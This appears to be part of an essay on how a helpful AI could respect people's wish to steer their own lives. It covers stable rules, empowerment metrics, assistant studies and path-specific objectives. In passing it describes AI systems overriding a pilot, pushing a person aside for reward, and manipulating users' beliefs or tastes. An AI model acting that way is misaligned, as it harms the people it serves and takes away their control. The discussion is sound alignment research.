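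Experiments can, however, show that a preference depends on a mistake. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) found that people would pay to decide which of two identical lotteries to play. They argue that these people thought choosing would improve their luck. Someone who paid for that reason should stop once she understands the odds. The successful solvers in Paderborn, by contrast, knew that their answer was right and that refusing would leave the bonus unchanged, so they weren't paying for a larger bonus.

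The evidence also matters more on some theories of a good life than on others. If your life goes better when you get what you want, a reliable finding that you want your work to count is itself a reason to let it count. But if steering your own life is good for you whether or not you want it, a student's choice to keep her 10 cents shows what she wants but not what is good for her. On either theory, a willingness to pay €2.10 when the bonus is certain is very weak evidence about whether to give up a guaranteed $1,000,000 before you know how the year will go.

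## How could a helper respect such a preference, and must it?

The experimenters in Paderborn gave the students the choice to refuse help by paying 10 cents. A helper that wants to benefit someone with the same wish has to work out for itself how to hold back. On the first view, it is hard to see how a "poor Friendly AI" could do this. In the $250 case it could give the flat grant, but Yudkowsky wanted an answer that would also cover health, careers and anything else a very capable AI could improve.

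### A world with better rules

In *Free to Optimize*, he suggests that such an AI might give people "a world that works on improved rules" and otherwise leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to use them to shape their own futures together. He compares these rules to gravity. People pray to gods, but nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because everyone knows it doesn't adapt to anybody's needs, so they learn how it works and build the aeroplane accordingly. He doesn't claim that this is the best form of help, only that any alternative should be at least as good.

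He took the idea from *stare decisis*, the principle that courts must follow earlier decisions. The principle had once seemed absurd to him, since later judges should know more than earlier ones, and no engineer would treat an old design as binding. He changed his mind when he learned that the usual justification is people's need to know the legal consequences of a contract before they sign it. On this account, judges keep the law predictable so that others can plan, even if a different ruling would sometimes have been better. A commenter added that judges who know their rulings will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule rather than just favour the more likeable party.

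Another commenter pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued for a predictable legal system with the same rules for everyone. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann 2024) summarizes another of Hayek's arguments, that market prices bring together what many people know, which a central planner can't do. The argument about prices is weaker against a helper that already knows your mind. But predictability still matters, because you can't plan around an agent whose actions you can't foresee, however well it knows you.

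The commenter who preferred fixed unemployment benefits to an official's discretion also worried that the official might try to improve people, for example by paying less to anyone who seemed likely to laze around. Fixed rules prevent this, but they don't guarantee that your work will count. For example, the floor helper's rule, "We will bring everyone up to $1,000,000", is short, stable and public. Someone else in the discussion proposed a small flat grant, an unconditional income that is enough to survive on, with people keeping whatever they earn on top. You could plan around either scheme, but only the unconditional income would satisfy the second view. In this respect gravity is a better model than law, because its pull doesn't weaken when someone is about to fall.

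### Can people understand rules this good?

One commenter doubted that the improvements people want would be simple. To apply a rule against accidental deaths, for instance, a system would have to tell an accident from a dangerous stunt. Applying rules like that might take something as complicated as a mind, and people could end up living under an alien mind, even if a friendly one. The commenter wondered whether the system should at least seem like a person, since people are good at predicting each other.

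Yudkowsky replied that people only have to understand the rules, not the process that produced them. An AI could think about a rule in ways nobody could follow, as long as the result was something people could use. He also distinguished what is simple for people from what is simple mathematically. Judges reason in complicated ways, but we can often predict them by reasoning the same way, so they seem simpler to us than Maxwell's equations, which are mathematically much simpler.

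This reply works well for the flat grant, which takes one line to state, but less well where a good rule needs exceptions. Yudkowsky admits that modern law does badly by his own standard, and suggests a constitutional limit under which one person could read all of the law in a month. A commenter thought the best tax code would take about a page. Another answered that a single American tax credit for low earners takes several pages, and asked how the one-page code would define income. A third argued that law can be unambiguous or easy to understand, but not both. If the wording is simple, an official has to decide the hard cases, and so is again deciding what people deserve.

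### Does choosing the rules choose the result?

Even a simple rule may not leave your future to you if the helper that chose it knows exactly what you will do under it. Suppose the helper considers a thousand rules, foresees the outcome of each, and picks the one whose outcome it likes best. You still make your own choices, but you end up where the helper wanted. One commenter asked for "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI dreams up". *Why FAI will not be an expected utility maximizer*, a short forum post, argues that a superintelligent maximizer would put the world into exactly the state it ranked highest, so humans would have no say in what happened.

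Foresight alone isn't a problem. The test is what the helper would have announced if you had been going to earn less, as it is for a floor helper that announces its $250 as a fixed gift. If the helper chose a grant of $1,000,000 so that you would end with exactly $1,999,750, it is still the target helper and only did its calculation one step earlier.

So the helper can know how hard you will work, provided this knowledge doesn't affect which rule it chooses. This also partly answers the forum post, which assumes the AI cares only about the state of the world it produces. An AI could instead rank its policies partly by how much they let people's choices matter. It would still be maximizing something, but it would have a reason to leave people a say.

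Limiting the helper in this way is harder when one rule covers many people. Suppose the helper gives a million people the same flat grant, set so that their average total will be $1,500,000. If one person earns an extra dollar, the grant falls by a millionth of a dollar, so that person keeps almost all of the gain. But if everyone earns $1,000 more, the grant falls by $1,000 and nobody is any richer. The population can't change its average, even though each person can change their own total. Yudkowsky wanted people to shape their futures *together*, so he would have reason to object. To avoid this, the helper would have to ignore its forecast of the whole population's earnings, even if that forecast showed that the rule would work badly.

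### Measuring the room a helper leaves

A helper that wants your choices to matter also needs some way to compare policies. Researchers in AI use a measure called *empowerment*, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states that a person can reach. The formal definition is:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is what you do and S is the state you end up in. I(A; S) is their *mutual information*, or how much you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is taken over all ways of assigning probabilities to your possible actions.

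Suppose you can either do nothing or earn $999,750. The flat-grant helper leaves you two possible totals, so your empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The floor helper leaves you only one, so your empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom gives the same two scores. An AI that tried to increase your empowerment would choose the flat grant, even without knowing what you wanted the money for.

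However, the answer depends on how you describe the results. If the description includes who earned the money, the floor helper also leaves you 1 bit, because a million from work and a million from a gift are different states. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) similarly finds that a system trained to maximize empowerment is sensitive to how it represents the world.

Empowerment also depends on when you measure it. After the floor helper has paid $250 and left, you can end with $250 or $1,000,000, so your empowerment is 1 bit. It is 0 bits only if you measure from before the payment and let the forecast change with your decision. Empowerment therefore can't settle the dispute between the first and second views, because you have to choose between them before you can calculate it.

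Another weakness of counting results is that it doesn't measure how good they are. A helper would score 1 bit whether it left hard workers one dollar richer than idle people or poorer than them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that empowerment has no clear meaning in terms of people's ability to reach their goals. It proposes measuring how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals, an approach inspired by Amartya Sen's work on welfare. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a similar measure that includes what people know about the AI's actions. This fits the argument for stable rules, since you can do more with a policy you understand than with the same policy kept secret.

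Several recent systems use *effective empowerment*, which is based only on how you actually behave. It is a poor guide for a helper that can foresee your choices. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, show that effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about your next action. With two options, that limit is 0.47 bits if the helper is 90 per cent sure what you will do, 0.08 bits if it is 99 per cent sure, and zero if it is certain. A perfect predictor would therefore score both the flat grant and the floor at zero, even though your work still adds to your total under the flat grant, however predictable you are. Such a helper would do better with the original measure, which is based on everything you could do.

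### Assistants that try to empower people

Du and colleagues tested empowerment in a simulation in which heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks, but it didn't know where the person wanted to go. When the assistant treated every square as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one, the person reached the goal in only 50 per cent of trials. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on top of the goal. An assistant that tried to increase the person's empowerment succeeded every time, although the person needed more steps. But when the assistant knew that the goal was one of two squares, inferring the goal also worked every time and was quicker.

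Du and colleagues then had twenty people try to land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant's help. Adding a rough version of empowerment to the assistant's aims raised successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. But with too much weight on empowerment, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the pilot's options open without helping them land.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example of the same problem. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. The paper proves that effective empowerment, over a long enough period, sets a lower limit on how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. In the $250 case, this means that people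 are as likely to want to end with $250 as with $1,000,000. Anyone who values the floor helper's safety net will reject that assumption, since the floor only takes away the chance to end up poorer.

Ellis and colleagues built a programming assistant that predicts what the programmer will type and suggests text only up to the point where the prediction becomes too uncertain. The programmer then makes the next real decision. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an assistant that stopped after a fixed length. Participants also accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's. The study was small and used only competition-style puzzles, but it shows that a helper can use a forecast to leave decisions to you, whereas the floor helper uses one to cancel the effect of your decisions.

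Helping one person keep control can reduce another person's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that shared a small grid with its user and a bystander. When the assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, it reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on which actions it could take. When it tried to infer the user's goal, the range was 49 to 96 per cent, with the highest figure coming from an assistant that could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues then gave equal weight to both people's empowerment in 106 layouts where considering only the user's had reduced the bystander's. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less.

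A helper also can't rely on people's approval to tell whether it is leaving them in charge. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that risked distorting people's beliefs or leading them to judge or act against their own values. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, and a floor helper would probably get excellent ratings too.

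### Removing the reward for changing you

A helper could also satisfy your preference by changing it, for example by persuading you that steering your own life is overrated. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive to do this. The AI's designers first decide which parts of the world are *delicate*, meaning that they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to say how they should be. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The AI then evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so it gets credit only for what it achieves by means other than changing that part.

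In their example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the person's position counts as delicate, the AI calculates the value of pushing as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, it will take the short path.

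Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated article recommender. It slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but it couldn't stop the change. Even random recommendations changed their tastes, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method removes the AI's incentive to change people, but the AI still changes them as a side effect. Outside a simulation, it is also hard to work out what would have happened under the default action, and somebody has to make the moral decision about what counts as delicate.

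If your wish to steer counts as delicate, the helper gains nothing by talking you out of it. But this doesn't rule out the floor helper, whose $250 goes straight into your account without changing what you want or how hard you work. Farquhar's method limits which effects the helper gets credit for, while the second view requires a limit on what the helper considers when deciding how much to give.

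### What respecting the preference costs

The flat grant gives you both security and control, but it is expensive. With a billion dollars, a floor helper could bring four million people like you up to $1,000,000, while a helper that gave flat grants could help only a thousand. If you insist on the flat grant, other people may go without help so that your work can count in full.

A cheaper compromise is for the helper to pay half of any shortfall from $1,000,000. If you earned nothing that year, you would have $500,000, and each dollar you earned would add 50 cents to your total. If you earned $999,750, the helper would give you $125, which would leave you $125 short of a million.

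The fixed gift is cheap too, but it leaves you with $250 if you spend the year in hospital. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* wanted the AI to handle the worst dangers, such as illness, accidental death and asteroids, and leave the rest to people. Another wanted to be able to drop out now and then and rest somewhere easier, because people can despair. An exception for serious illness takes away very little control, since people rarely choose to be ill, and the helper could publish the terms in advance like an insurance policy. Bad decisions are harder to handle, because you have a floor again if the helper rescues you from all of them, but if it never does, it may have to let you ruin yourself in a way it foresaw.

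In Grossmann's experiments, one participant could either let another choose between €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average, or choose for him. Participants intervened over 60 per cent less often when the other person knew the odds. When they could pass on the odds, about 80 per cent did. A helper that thinks you have underestimated the risk of a bad year could likewise tell you how likely one is before it considers overruling you.

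Grossmann also found a bias towards safety. The person in charge imposed the €15 in 80 per cent of cases where both people preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52 per cent of cases where both preferred the lottery. An AI that learned from such decisions might give guaranteed minimums to people who would rather take the risk.

### What you can ask of a helper

Saying "My utility function is not up for grabs" doesn't settle what a helper owes you. A Friendly AI is supposed to act for people's good, so it has a reason to take your wish into account, along with everyone else's needs. If a rich uncle offers you $250 and you dislike how he arrived at that amount, he has no duty to give you a million dollars. You can refuse the $250, or ask him to tell you his rule in advance.

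The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what you have or do, from *external preferences*, about what others have or do. He argued that external preferences shouldn't count when we work out what would be best overall, because if they did, how well someone does would depend partly on what others think of her. Your wish to steer mentions the helper, but it seems mainly personal, because it is about what your own work does for your life. If you also wanted your neighbour to lose her floor helper because you resent people who grow rich without working, that preference would be external, and the helper could reasonably ignore it.

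If the helper has interests of its own, it also matters whether you are asking it to change what it does or how it thinks. You can reasonably ask your mother not to top up your bank account, or not to read your diary to find out how much you are spending. It would be unreasonable to ask her never to wonder whether you are running out of money, and she probably couldn't stop herself. The same would apply to an AI if its life could go better or worse. If the AI has no interests, a demand about how it thinks can't wrong it, though it might make the AI less useful to other people. A wish to steer your own life seldom requires such a demand, because that wish is about the helper's policy.
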